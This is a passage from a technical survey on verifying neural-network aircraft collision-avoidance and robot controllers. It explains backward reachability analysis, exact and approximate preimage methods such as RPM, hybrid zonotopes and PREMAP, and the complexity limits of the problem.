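They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions, but the system has to handle a straight-flying intruder and an error-free sensor. A collision under these conditions therefore shows a real weakness. A proof of safety under the same conditions would be much less informative, since it would not cover an intruder that turns.

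### One second backward

If speed and heading are the variables, the equations of motion contain sines and cosines. Bak and Tran use the two components of velocity instead. For an aircraft that turns at a constant rate of c radians per second,

dx/dt = vˣ,  dy/dt = vʸ

dvˣ/dt = −c vʸ,  dvʸ/dt = c vˣ

Every term is now a constant times a variable, so the equations are linear. The two aircraft together have eight variables, and the model takes the form ds/dt = A(c)s, where the matrix A(c) depends only on the advisory. Its solution over one second is

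s(t + 1) = exp(A(c)) s(t), and therefore s(t) = exp(−A(c)) s(t + 1)

The matrix exponential exp(A(c)) moves any state forward by one second, and exp(−A(c)) reverses this exactly. For example, if an ownship flying at 140 ft/s has just spent a second in a strong right turn and now heads due east, then one second ago it must have been 140 feet further west and 4 feet further south, with a heading 3 degrees north of east.

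The same matrix can move a whole set of states. Bak and Tran store each set as a polytope (a region with flat sides) with a linear map and an offset. Going back one second then takes a single matrix multiplication and adds no approximation error.

The networks are harder to run backward because it is difficult to find all the states that produce a given advisory. (*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes these sets, called preimages, exactly for ACAS Xu networks.) Bak and Tran avoid this problem with *state quantization*, rounding the state before the network receives it. If they round positions in steps of 500 feet, an intruder anywhere between 1,000 and 1,500 feet east of the ownship counts as 1,250 feet east. All states that round to the same values form a cell and produce the same advisory, so one forward run of the network is enough for the whole cell. The aircraft still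 move continuously, and the numbers inside the network are not rounded.

The search has six steps:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying due east at the moment of collision. For each cell, choose the advisory that the ownship was following when it arrived.
2. Move the cell back by one second, using the turn rate for that advisory.
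3. List all the rounded states that the resulting set touches.
4. Run the network on each of them. Which network was in use depends on the advisory before that one, so try all five.
5. Keep the rounded states for which the network outputs the advisory chosen in step 1. From the others, the ownship would have turned differently.
6. Repeat from step 2 with what is left, using the earlier advisory. If every rounded state matched, the set can stay in one piece. Otherwise, split it along the cell borders and follow each part separately.

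A branch ends when no rounded state matches. If it leads back to a rounded state entirely outside the system's range, the rounded system collides when started from that state.

For the first search, Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision circle. Combined with 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, five advisories and two vertical cases, they give 1,267,200 starting cells. Starting from the collision keeps this number down, because a 500-foot grid over the system's whole range would have about 46,000 squares instead of four.

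The number of cells still limits the method. The state has five dimensions (two for position, two for the speeds and one for the heading), so halving every step size multiplies the number of cells by 32. Longer trajectories also make the sets larger. A cell that covers a 100 ft/s range of intruder speeds stretches over 6,000 feet after a minute, unless the network's outputs have reduced it along the way.

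### Why the search works, and what it needs from the dynamics

Bak and Tran prove that if every branch from every cell dies out, the rounded system is safe. Suppose a run still ended in a collision. Its final state would lie in one of the starting cells, and moving that cell back one second would give a set containing the run's previous state. Given the rounded version of that previous state, the network outputs the advisory the ownship followed, so step 5 keeps the state. The same reasoning applies to each earlier second, until the search reaches the start of the run and reports it. In theory, a branch could go back forever without leaving the system's range, but they never saw this happen.

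This argument relies on knowing the matrix. If the ownship turned at 2.8 degrees per second instead of 3, the set in step 2 could miss the true previous state. If the turn rate is uncertain but bounded, an analyst could move the cell back under every possible rate and keep the union, which gives a may-set. The proof of safety would still hold, but a branch that reached the outside would only show that a collision is possible.

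The search can also report false collisions, because rounding changes some advisories and the starting cells are slightly too large (the four squares stick out beyond the circle). Bak and Tran therefore take a point from each set of failing starts and simulate the original networks from that point without rounding. Because the dynamics are deterministic, one run is enough to show whether that start leads to a collision. If it doesn't, Bak and Tran halve one of the step sizes and search again.

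They prove that this procedure ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. They consider a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in a collision. Each advisory multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so the whole run maps the ball to an ellipsoid of unsafe states with nonzero volume. Once the cells are small enough, one of them fits inside the ellipsoid, and tracing it back under the same advisories leads into the ball. Different earlier advisories may lead to the same state, so the search has to follow every possible history to be sure of finding the one that leads back to the ball.

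This argument would not hold for the cart from the first example. When the cart brakes, speeds 0 and 1 both become 0, so two states merge into one and no matrix can separate them again. Dynamics like these can flatten the ball until no cell fits inside it. The guarantee for ACAS Xu also has little practical use if collisions occur only from isolated starting states, since the refinement may have to continue down to the precision of 32-bit numbers.

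### Four collisions

The first search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the original, unrounded networks also caused a collision. Further searches with restricted speeds found more unusual ones.

| Case | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Altitude | Duration | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same | 1 minute | 309 ft |
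| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same | 1 minute | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964.1 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | converging | 75 seconds | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s | same | 159 seconds | 471 ft |

In the first case, the system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps the ownship turning right until the collision. Bak and Tran point to the ownship's low speed and suggest extending the system's range so that the aircraft can turn earlier. But this starting state is not in the unavoidable set. According to the values in their trace, the aircraft would have passed about 490 feet apart if both had flown straight. One second of weak right turn would have increased the distance to about 580 feet, but turning for longer brought them closer together.

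In the second case, which is worse, the intruder comes from behind and the ownship is already clear of its path. If neither had turned, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The system instead orders a long right turn that takes the ownship back across the intruder's path. Bak and Tran consider this case particularly concerning because engineers usually evaluate such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

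In the 159-second case, the ownship turns left at 1.5 degrees per second for almost a minute and a half. Then, 16 seconds before the end, the intruder passes directly behind it, and the intruder's bearing jumps from −179 to +179 degrees. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. The physical situation has barely changed, but one of the network's inputs has gone from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect the same problem in a related set of networks, which made more errors than networks without angles among their inputs. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

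### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds limited to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes, with no cell taking longer than 63 seconds. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and refinement led to the collision at 964.1 ft/s, in which the aircraft came a foot and a half inside the 500-foot limit.

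The proof does not apply to the original networks. Near the border between two advisories, rounding can change the output, so the unrounded system may take a path the search did not cover. Bak and Tran suggest adding rounding to the real system, which would slightly worsen its performance. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table, and the proof would apply to it directly.

Checking for collisions only once a second can also miss some. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, move 2,400 feet relative to each other between checks, and the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it unnoticed. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are still real, since each one occurs at a moment they checked.

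### Random simulation

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each vertical case. At equal altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. These collisions are rarer because the aircraft also have to meet horizontally just as they lose vertical separation.

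Simulation would therefore have been enough to show that the system is unsafe at equal altitude, but it found only one type of failure. The ownship was slow, at 133.4 ft/s on average, and the intruder fast, at 997.8 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.) Backward search found collisions far outside the range of the simulated ones:

| | Most extreme in 150 million simulations | Found by backward search |
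|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, converging | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

An engineer who had only the simulations might have concluded that the system is safe whenever the ownship flies faster than 500 ft/s.

### Forward analysis

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had earlier analyzed HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system inspired by ACAS Xu, by working forward. They divided the states into 74.1 million cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell. They then followed these advisories from cell to cell until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. This set contained no collision, which proved the system safe for all time when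 the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s.

This took 227 CPU hours. Bak and Tran applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and finished in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is about two hours of processor time, roughly a hundredth of the 227 hours. The forward proof also covers networks that receive unrounded states.

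The two methods differ most when a proof fails. Julian and Kochenderfer's sets are outer approximations, so they may include collisions that the aircraft would never reach. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, the sets reached a collision, and they could not tell whether the aircraft would actually collide. They retrained the networks to issue alerts more readily, and the new version passed with turn rates that varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. Bak and Tran's method does not allow for such variation, but it produces starting states that can be replayed.

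Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves and covered the time between checks by enclosing the aircraft's motion over each whole second. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 ft/s, kept both aircraft at the same altitude and started the intruder 8,000 feet away. After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, and the rest remained undecided. They state that their method assumes deterministic behaviour.

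### The network, the table and the real system

Bak and Tran report no runs of the original table from the same starting states, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions. The table could well fail too, because its designers optimised it under a probabilistic model, balancing collision risk against unnecessary alerts, and accepted collisions that were sufficiently unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that a reachability proof has to rule out collisions of any probability, so it usually needs tighter limits on the aircraft's motion than the table's model does. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead derives probabilistic guarantees for related networks under a stochastic model.

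Christensen and colleagues correct the network's compression errors by running it at every grid point and storing the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. Together, the network and the stored corrections match the table at every grid point. The method guarantees nothing between those points, and any unsafe advisory in the table remains.

All of this work concerns prototypes. Bak and Tran tested networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu, so the collisions they found are not evidence about equipment built to the current standard. HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, differ even more from that equipment. According to Christensen and colleagues, the full specifications have state spaces up to 10,000 times the size of those in these open-source versions.

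### Safety without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that methods based on rounding analyse "only a surrogate system". This is a fair criticism of the proof at high speeds, but not of the collisions, which Bak and Tran confirmed on the original networks.

Teuber and colleagues' own method uses neither rounding nor a time horizon. It starts from a *control envelope*, a set of rules for which manoeuvres are acceptable in each state. Other researchers had already proved this envelope safe for unlimited time. The method then checks that every advisory from the network obeys the rules. This check covers only single decisions, but together with the earlier proof about the dynamics, it guarantees that the closed loop is safe.

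They applied it to VerticalCAS networks, which tell the ownship to climb or descend, and assumed the intruder was in level flight. Excluding clear-of-conflict advisories, they proved the networks safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For each of the other six previous advisories, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states. In one example, the network switches from a climb to a descent and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When they also let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found failures even for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

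## Exact sets for ReLU networks, and why they multiply as trajectories lengthen

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to avoid working out exactly which states produce a given advisory. For a ReLU network, those states can be computed exactly. Each unit outputs max(z, 0), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes z through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to run backward. But the number of linear pieces can double with every extra time step, which makes the exact computation difficult.

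### The preimage on one piece

Suppose the network computes y = Cx + d on some piece of its input space, where C is a matrix and d a vector. Write the unsafe outputs as a list of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b. Substituting for y gives A(Cx + d) ≤ b, so the unsafe inputs are

{x : ACx ≤ b − Ad}, intersected with the piece.

This is again a polyhedron (a region with flat sides), so an analyst can use it as the target for the next step back. The union over all pieces is the complete preimage. C does not have to be invertible, so the formula also works when several states merge into one, as the cart's speeds do when it brakes. The forward direction is harder when C is not invertible, because computing the image of a polyhedron then takes a separate projection algorithm.

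A network with two units is enough to show the method:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

This function is the tent map, named for its graph, which on [0, 1] rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. We can treat it as a closed loop in which the network outputs an action and the dynamics make that action the next state. Let the unsafe set be [0.9, 1].

Below ½ only the first unit is on, and f(x) = 2x. Above ½ both are on, and f(x) = 2 − 2x. The unsafe set is defined by −y ≤ −0.9 and y ≤ 1. On the upper piece, where C = −2 and d = 2, the formula turns these inequalities into 2x ≤ 1.1 and −2x ≤ −1, so x lies between 0.5 and 0.55. On the lower piece, x lies between 0.45 and 0.5. The two parts meet at ½, so the states that lead to the unsafe set in one step form a single interval, [0.45, 0.55].

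In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) do this calculation one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. In one example, they trained a small network to compute x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20, then asked which inputs would produce an output between 100 and 105. The training data contained no outputs that large, so a tester would not have known which inputs to try. The exact answer was two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the true parabola, the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83, so the network generalises badly.

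### Walking from piece to piece

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off. Most of these patterns never occur for any input. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* describes an algorithm that visits only those that do:

1. Choose any input, run the network and note which units are on. This pattern determines C and d.
2. For each unit, write down the linear inequality that keeps it on or off. Together, these inequalities enclose the piece.
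3. Discard every inequality that the others already imply. To test one, maximise its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum stays within its bound, the inequality is redundant.
4. Each remaining inequality is a face that the piece shares with a neighbour. Cross it by switching the unit that produced it, along with any other units that switch at the same face.
5. Add the neighbour's pattern to a list unless it is already there, and continue until every pattern on the list has had its turn.

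The pieces all connect through shared faces, so the walk reaches every one. RPM applies the preimage formula to each piece as it goes and can stop at the first unsafe input. Earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and produced no result until they finished.

RPM's developers tested it on four ACAS Xu networks, checking the requirement that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They compared it with one other exact reachability method, "face lattice", which works layer by layer, and with two general-purpose network verifiers, Reluplex and Marabou.

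| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| 1,8 | unsafe | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| 3,8 | safe | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| 5,6 | safe | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

RPM took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method to prove a network safe, because a proof requires visiting every piece. It was hundreds of times faster at finding a violation, although this presumably depends on where the walk begins. Each run checks a single decision, so "unsafe" here means a bad advisory rather than a collision.

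### Fifty steps as one deep network

If a ReLU network F maps the current state to the next one, connecting T copies of F end to end produces a longer ReLU network that computes the state T steps later. If F has N units and L layers, the longer network has TN units and TL layers. Its preimage is the backward reachable set for exactly T steps, and RPM can process this network like any other.

For this to work, the whole closed loop has to be a ReLU network. A ReLU policy with linear dynamics qualifies, but a real pendulum does not, because its equation of motion contains a sine. RPM's developers therefore trained a network with 12 units to imitate a damped pendulum over a tenth of a second, and chained 50 copies into a network of 600 units. For starting angles within 90 degrees of rest and speeds up to 90 degrees per second, the long network had 2,781 pieces. The forward calculation took 87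 seconds on a laptop from 2013. (The paper's abstract gives 87 seconds for the forward and backward sets together.)

They then worked backward to find the states from which the pendulum is almost at rest after 50 steps, within 5 degrees and 2 degrees per second. All of these states had positive angles. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, so the set, though exact for the network, was missing its mirror-image half. The developers suggest using such discoveries to guide retraining.

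### Half a billion failing intervals from two units

The tent map is a much harder case than the pendulum. Its one-step set is [0.45, 0.55]. Each state in this interval has two predecessors, one on either side of ½, so the two-step set consists of [0.225, 0.275] and [0.725, 0.775]. Each further step doubles the number of intervals and halves their width.

| Steps to the unsafe set | Intervals | Width of each | Total length | Length of the smallest interval around them all |
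|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.998 |
| t | 2^(t−1) | 0.1/2^(t−1) | 0.1 | 1 − 0.9/2^(t−1) |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | almost 1 |

Enclosing all the intervals in a single interval keeps the description short, but after three steps that interval already covers 77.5% of the states, even though only 10% of all states fail.

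It's still easy to find a failure. A random start has a one-in-ten chance of being in the unsafe set at step 30, and checking it takes 30 evaluations of a tiny formula. Only the complete list of failures takes a lot of computation, and it would not be much use, because the intervals of starting states that fail at step 30 are so narrow and close together that no realistic sensor could detect whether the system was starting in one of them.

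Composing thirty copies of the tent map gives a network with only 60 units but 2³⁰ linear pieces on [0, 1], more than a billion. The RPM paper gives a rule of thumb that a network with N units and n inputs has roughly Nⁿ pieces. The rule gives 60 pieces for the tent map network and 360,000 for the 50-step pendulum network, which has 600 units and two inputs. RPM found 2,781 pieces for the pendulum within the chosen range. The tent map's doubling of pieces with each copy is a worst case, and trained networks can have far fewer.

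### When the pieces stay few

The tent map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half. The stretching makes the failing intervals narrower at each step back, and the folding doubles their number. The rule x′ = x/2 neither stretches nor folds. Under this rule, a state would have to lie between 1.8 and 2 to reach the same unsafe set in one step. No such state exists in [0, 1], so the search ends immediately. A controller that draws states together tends to have this effect, because its backward sets spread out and soon leave the range the engineer cares about.

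A map cannot fold if every state has exactly one predecessor. If the map is also continuous in both directions, the preimage of a connected set is connected. RPM can then start inside the preimage and cross only the faces of pieces that belong to it. A longer version of *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* gives a test for invertibility. The map is invertible if, for each r, the determinant of the first r rows and columns of C is nonzero and has the same sign on every piece. The tent map fails this test because its slopes, 2 and −2, have opposite signs.

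A network trained to imitate a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables, passed the test. One step of the network had 248 pieces and ten steps had 33,946, a 137-fold increase for ten times as many units. This is not far from the hundredfold increase expected from the rule of thumb. Because the preimage was connected, RPM had to explore only 2,735 of the ten-step network's pieces, which took one minute instead of 16.

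A connected set can still consist of many polyhedra, so it also helps to merge them. RPM's developers did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. They represented the closed loop, including the camera, as one ReLU network with two state variables. For a single 0.2-second step, the network had 93,298 pieces, which took 44 hours to list. They then worked backward from two stable positions one step at a time, merging polyhedra after each step. The set of states that reach these positions within 51 steps consisted of 13,805 polyhedra, fewer than the number of pieces in the one-step network. This set took far longer to compute than the pendulum's, even though both systems have two state variables, because the network for each step was much more complicated.

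### Storing the set without listing its pieces

A set made up of many pieces can have a short description. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses one such description, the hybrid zonotope, to compute exact backward sets for a ReLU policy π with known linear dynamics, x′ = Mx + Kπ(x).

An ordinary *zonotope* consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A *hybrid zonotope* adds vectors whose multiplier must be exactly −1 or 1, and equations that link the multipliers:

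Z = {c + Gξ + Hβ : every ξᵢ between −1 and 1, every βⱼ equal to −1 or 1, Pξ + Qβ = r}

The graph of a single ReLU consists of two line segments, and one binary number selects between them. Zhang and colleagues combine these graphs layer by layer to obtain the graph of the whole policy, which is the set of all pairs (x, π(x)). To go back one step, they keep the pairs for which Mx + Kπ(x) lies in the target, which adds one equation per state variable. Each choice of values for the binary numbers β selects one flat-sided piece of the set, so a set with 20 binary numbers can have up to about a million pieces.

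For a policy with N hidden units and a system with n state variables, each step back adds N binary variables, 4N continuous ones and 3N + n equations, plus any needed to describe the allowed range of states. The description therefore grows linearly with the horizon. In the paper's first example, the policy controls the acceleration of a point on a line. The policy has 15 hidden units, plus two that clip the action to between −1 and 1. Five steps back, the set has 5 × 17 = 85 binary variables, 352 continuous ones and 265 equations.

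Building all five sets took 0.045 seconds. Checking whether any of them contained a possible starting state took another 0.64 seconds, and none did, so the system was safe for five steps. Two methods that compute outer approximations took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds on the same problem and raised a false alarm. For a ground robot with four state variables, the five-step computation needed 95 binary variables, and the safety check took 0.75 seconds.

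By the same formulas, 30 steps of the tent map would take 60 binary variables, 271 continuous ones and 210 equations. A small file could then describe more than 500 million intervals exactly. However, solving time can still grow exponentially, because a solver has to find out whether any combination of binary values gives a possible start, and in the worst case it may have to try a large share of them. Both of the paper's examples stop after five steps, so they give little evidence of how solving time grows with the horizon. If the solver takes too long, an analyst can let the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1. The check then becomes an ordinary linear programme, but the set is only an outer approximation.

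### Pieces, action sequences and table entries

The growth in pieces is separate from the growth in possible action sequences. With three actions, the cart has 3³⁰ sequences of 30 actions, or about 200 trillion. A fixed policy removes the need to consider all these sequences, but the number of pieces can still grow, as the tent map shows.

If the states fit in a finite table, even the open-loop sets take little computation. The recursion has to process each state-action pair at most once per step, because all action sequences that pass through the same state share the rest of the calculation.

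| Calculation | Growth with the horizon T | Example for T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| List the linear pieces of the set | can double with each step | tent map: 536,870,912 intervals |
| Try every action sequence from one start | number of actions to the power T | cart: about 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences |
| Run the recursion over a finite table | at most states × actions for each step | cart: 54 × 30 = 1,620 look-ups |

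A continuous state fits in a table only if the engineer divides it into cells, as in the pursuit game and the ACAS Xu search, and even small cells can become too coarse as the horizon grows. Dividing [0, 1] into 1,000 cells for the tent map limits the table to 1,000 entries. But from the eleventh step back, neighbouring failing intervals are less than one cell apart, so every cell contains a failing start. An outer approximation made of these cells would cover the whole range and could not certify any start as safe.

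### Exact and approximate preimages

Matoba and Fleuret (2020) published an exact method for computing a network's preimages. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own approximations on VCAS, a set of nine networks that issue climb and descent advisories. The networks are tiny, with one hidden layer of 21 units. On average, the exact method took 6,363 seconds and returned 131 polytopes. PREMAP found an inner approximation with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds and an outer approximation with one polytope in one second. The outer approximation was only 4% larger than the true set.

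PREMAP first replaces the network with linear lower and upper bounds that hold over a whole box of inputs. The inputs whose lower bound satisfies the output condition form an inner approximation, because the true output must satisfy it too. Removing the inputs whose upper bound fails the condition leaves an outer approximation, since the true output must also fail there. If the result is too rough, PREMAP splits the box and repeats the process, starting where the gap in volume is largest.

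On the tent map, the usual lower bound over [0, 1] is zero. This is below 0.9, so the inner approximation is empty. A single split at ½ fixes this, because the function is linear on each half and the bounds become exact.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists slightly different timings for VCAS and adds two methods that rely on sampling:

| Method | Time | Share of the true set covered | Error |
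|---|---|---|---|
| Matoba and Fleuret, exact | 6,352 s | 100% | 0% |
| PREMAP, inner approximation | 12.8 s | 90.8% | 0% |
| ε-ProVe, sampling | 0.65 s | 90.48% | 0.02% |
| RF-ProVe, sampling | 0.3 s | 90.5% | 0.06% |

The 6,352 seconds is the runtime of one particular exact method. RPM, which the VCAS comparison does not include, listed all 2,781 pieces of a 600-unit network in 87 seconds, although that network had only two inputs. Still, the survey reports that exact methods run out of memory on larger networks because they split the set into too many pieces. Matoba and Fleuret's method could not process any of the three larger control policies in the PREMAP tests. The largest of these had two layers of 256 units, and for its widest input range PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of the preimage.

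An inner approximation is enough to prove that a network gives the right answer over most of a region. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), which introduced an earlier version of PREMAP, includes an example from aircraft collision avoidance. The intruder is below the ownship and descending while the ownship climbs, and the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". In under six seconds, the method proved that a VCAS network gives this advisory in at least 90.8% of such encounters, leaving the other 9.2% unproven.

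If the preimage consists of failures, the missing 9% could be mistaken for safe states, and the losses may compound over a trajectory. If each backward step kept 90% of the set's volume, only about 4% would remain after 30 steps. An outer approximation that grew by an excess 4% per step would be more than three times the correct size after 30 steps.

### How hard the problem is in general

Better algorithms can help with particular networks, but the general problem is hard even for a single pass through a network. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any input in a given polyhedron leads to an output in another, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) recount in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof. A proposed failure is therefore quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose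 solutions are quick to check, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. The same is true over a fixed horizon for a closed loop made of ReLU units, because T steps are just one longer network.

Describing all the failures is harder still. Marzari and colleagues had earlier shown that exact enumeration is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. The NP-complete version only requires deciding whether there is one.

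Without a limit on the horizon, the problem becomes *undecidable*, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, started from a single state. As with the tent map, the network's output becomes the next state. They make the closed loop imitate a *two-counter machine*, a primitive computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one if the counter is not zero, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

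The three state variables hold the current line number p and the two counters. The network needs a signal a that is 1 when p equals a particular line ℓ and 0 for any other whole number. A small tent does this:

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

The value a is 1 when the machine is on line ℓ and 0 otherwise. To add one to a counter c on that line, the network outputs c + a. To subtract one, it outputs ReLU(c − a), which never falls below zero. For a jump, it changes the line number using ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is zero. Schilling and Zimmermann build one block of units for each line and run all the blocks in parallel, but only the block for the current line changes anything. The unsafe set contains every state whose line number is that of the stop instruction. The closed loop reaches this set if and only if the machine stops,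 so an algorithm that could always decide safety could also decide whether any such machine stops.

The counters in this construction can grow without limit, unlike the speed of a real vehicle, but bounding them would not by itself make the problem decidable. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved undecidability for networks whose units never exceed 1, which can store unlimited information in the digits after the decimal point. A real computer keeps only finitely many digits, so in principle the table recursion always finishes, but three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, too many to check in practice.

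An analyst can check a horizon of one step, then two, then three. This search eventually finds a failure if one exists, but because the problem is undecidable, it may never end if the system is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the search works for dynamics that switch between several linear rules, a class that includes models of adaptive cruise control.

Many safe systems can still be proved safe for all time, because their backward sets become empty or stop changing. The cart's did so after five steps. The RPM paper gives a larger example, a learned model of a pendulum with a motor, whose one-step network has 217 pieces. The computation starts from all states within the limits on angle and speed, and repeatedly removes those from which no allowed torque leads to a remaining state. The set stopped changing after 61 steps and ten hours, and consisted of 958 polyhedra. From any state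 in it, some sequence of torques keeps the modelled pendulum within its limits forever. All other states belong to the unavoidable set.

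## A robot steering past an obstacle: outer bounds for linear dynamics

An analyst who only wants to prove that a policy avoids an obstacle can replace the exact sets with outer approximations. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* presents BReach-LP, a method that computes these approximations in seconds for a neural policy with linear dynamics. In one test, BReach-LP proved a robot safe where forward analysis raised a false alarm.

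### Two routes around a square

The robot's state x is its position in the plane, and its action u is a velocity of up to 1 in each direction. Each step lasts one second, so x′ = x + u. The obstacle is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The robot starts somewhere in a unit square centred on (−5, 0) and approaches the obstacle from the left.

The policy is a network with two layers of ten ReLU units, trained to imitate a hand-written rule. The rule steers the robot over the obstacle when the robot is above the horizontal axis, and under the obstacle when the robot is below the axis.

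A forward analysis computes where the robot could be after each step. If all the starting positions are above the axis, the trajectories stay together and a small box around them clears the obstacle. If the starting region is centred on the axis, the trajectories split into two groups, and a box that contains both also contains the obstacle between them. The analysis then cannot certify the robot as safe, even though no trajectory comes near a collision.

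BReach-LP starts from the obstacle instead. Over the same nine steps, its boxes stay close to the obstacle and never touch the starting square, which proves the robot safe. Computing them took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward sets.

As a check, the same paper retrained the policy with a deliberate bug that steers the robot diagonally towards the obstacle. The fifth and sixth backward sets then overlapped the starting square, so the method could not certify the policy as safe. A simulated robot did hit the obstacle after six seconds.

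### When to work forward

The false alarm comes from the shape of the sets, since an exact forward set would have a hole where the obstacle is. Backward boxes have the same weakness when the starting states that lead to failure lie in separate groups, as they did for the tent map. Backward analysis does well here because the policy pushes the robot away from a single compact obstacle.

Rober and colleagues argue that splitting the starting square would help the forward method only if the split followed the network's dividing line perfectly. This seems too strong. A ReLU network is continuous, so trajectories that start close enough together stay close for nine steps. On the axis, the hand-written rule slows the robot and stops it short of x = −2, one unit in front of the obstacle. If the network copies this behaviour, a fine enough split would work, although the cells near the dividing line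 might have to be tiny.

Everett and colleagues recommend choosing between forward and backward analysis according to which set is known in advance and which changes often. If the obstacle is fixed and the robot may start anywhere, the backward sets need computing only once, and each new start can then be quickly compared with them. If the start is known and the obstacles move, the forward sets are worth reusing.

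Forward analysis also has an easier first step, because tools for bounding a network need a region of inputs and the starting set provides one. This let Everett and colleagues compute forward sets in about 25 seconds for a model of part of the International Space Station that has 270 state variables, while the largest system in the backward experiments described here has six.

### Why the network does not run backward

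Linear dynamics without a network are straightforward to analyze backward. A ReLU network is harder to reverse because a unit that outputs zero could have received any negative number, so its set of possible inputs is unbounded. The weight matrices can also lose information. If a layer turns five numbers into one, the output leaves four degrees of freedom undetermined.

The exact methods in the previous section deal with this by treating each linear piece separately. BReach-LP instead searches for the failing states within the open-loop set, where an ordinary forward tool can bound the network, so it never runs the network backward.

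For dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu + c, each step back has three parts:

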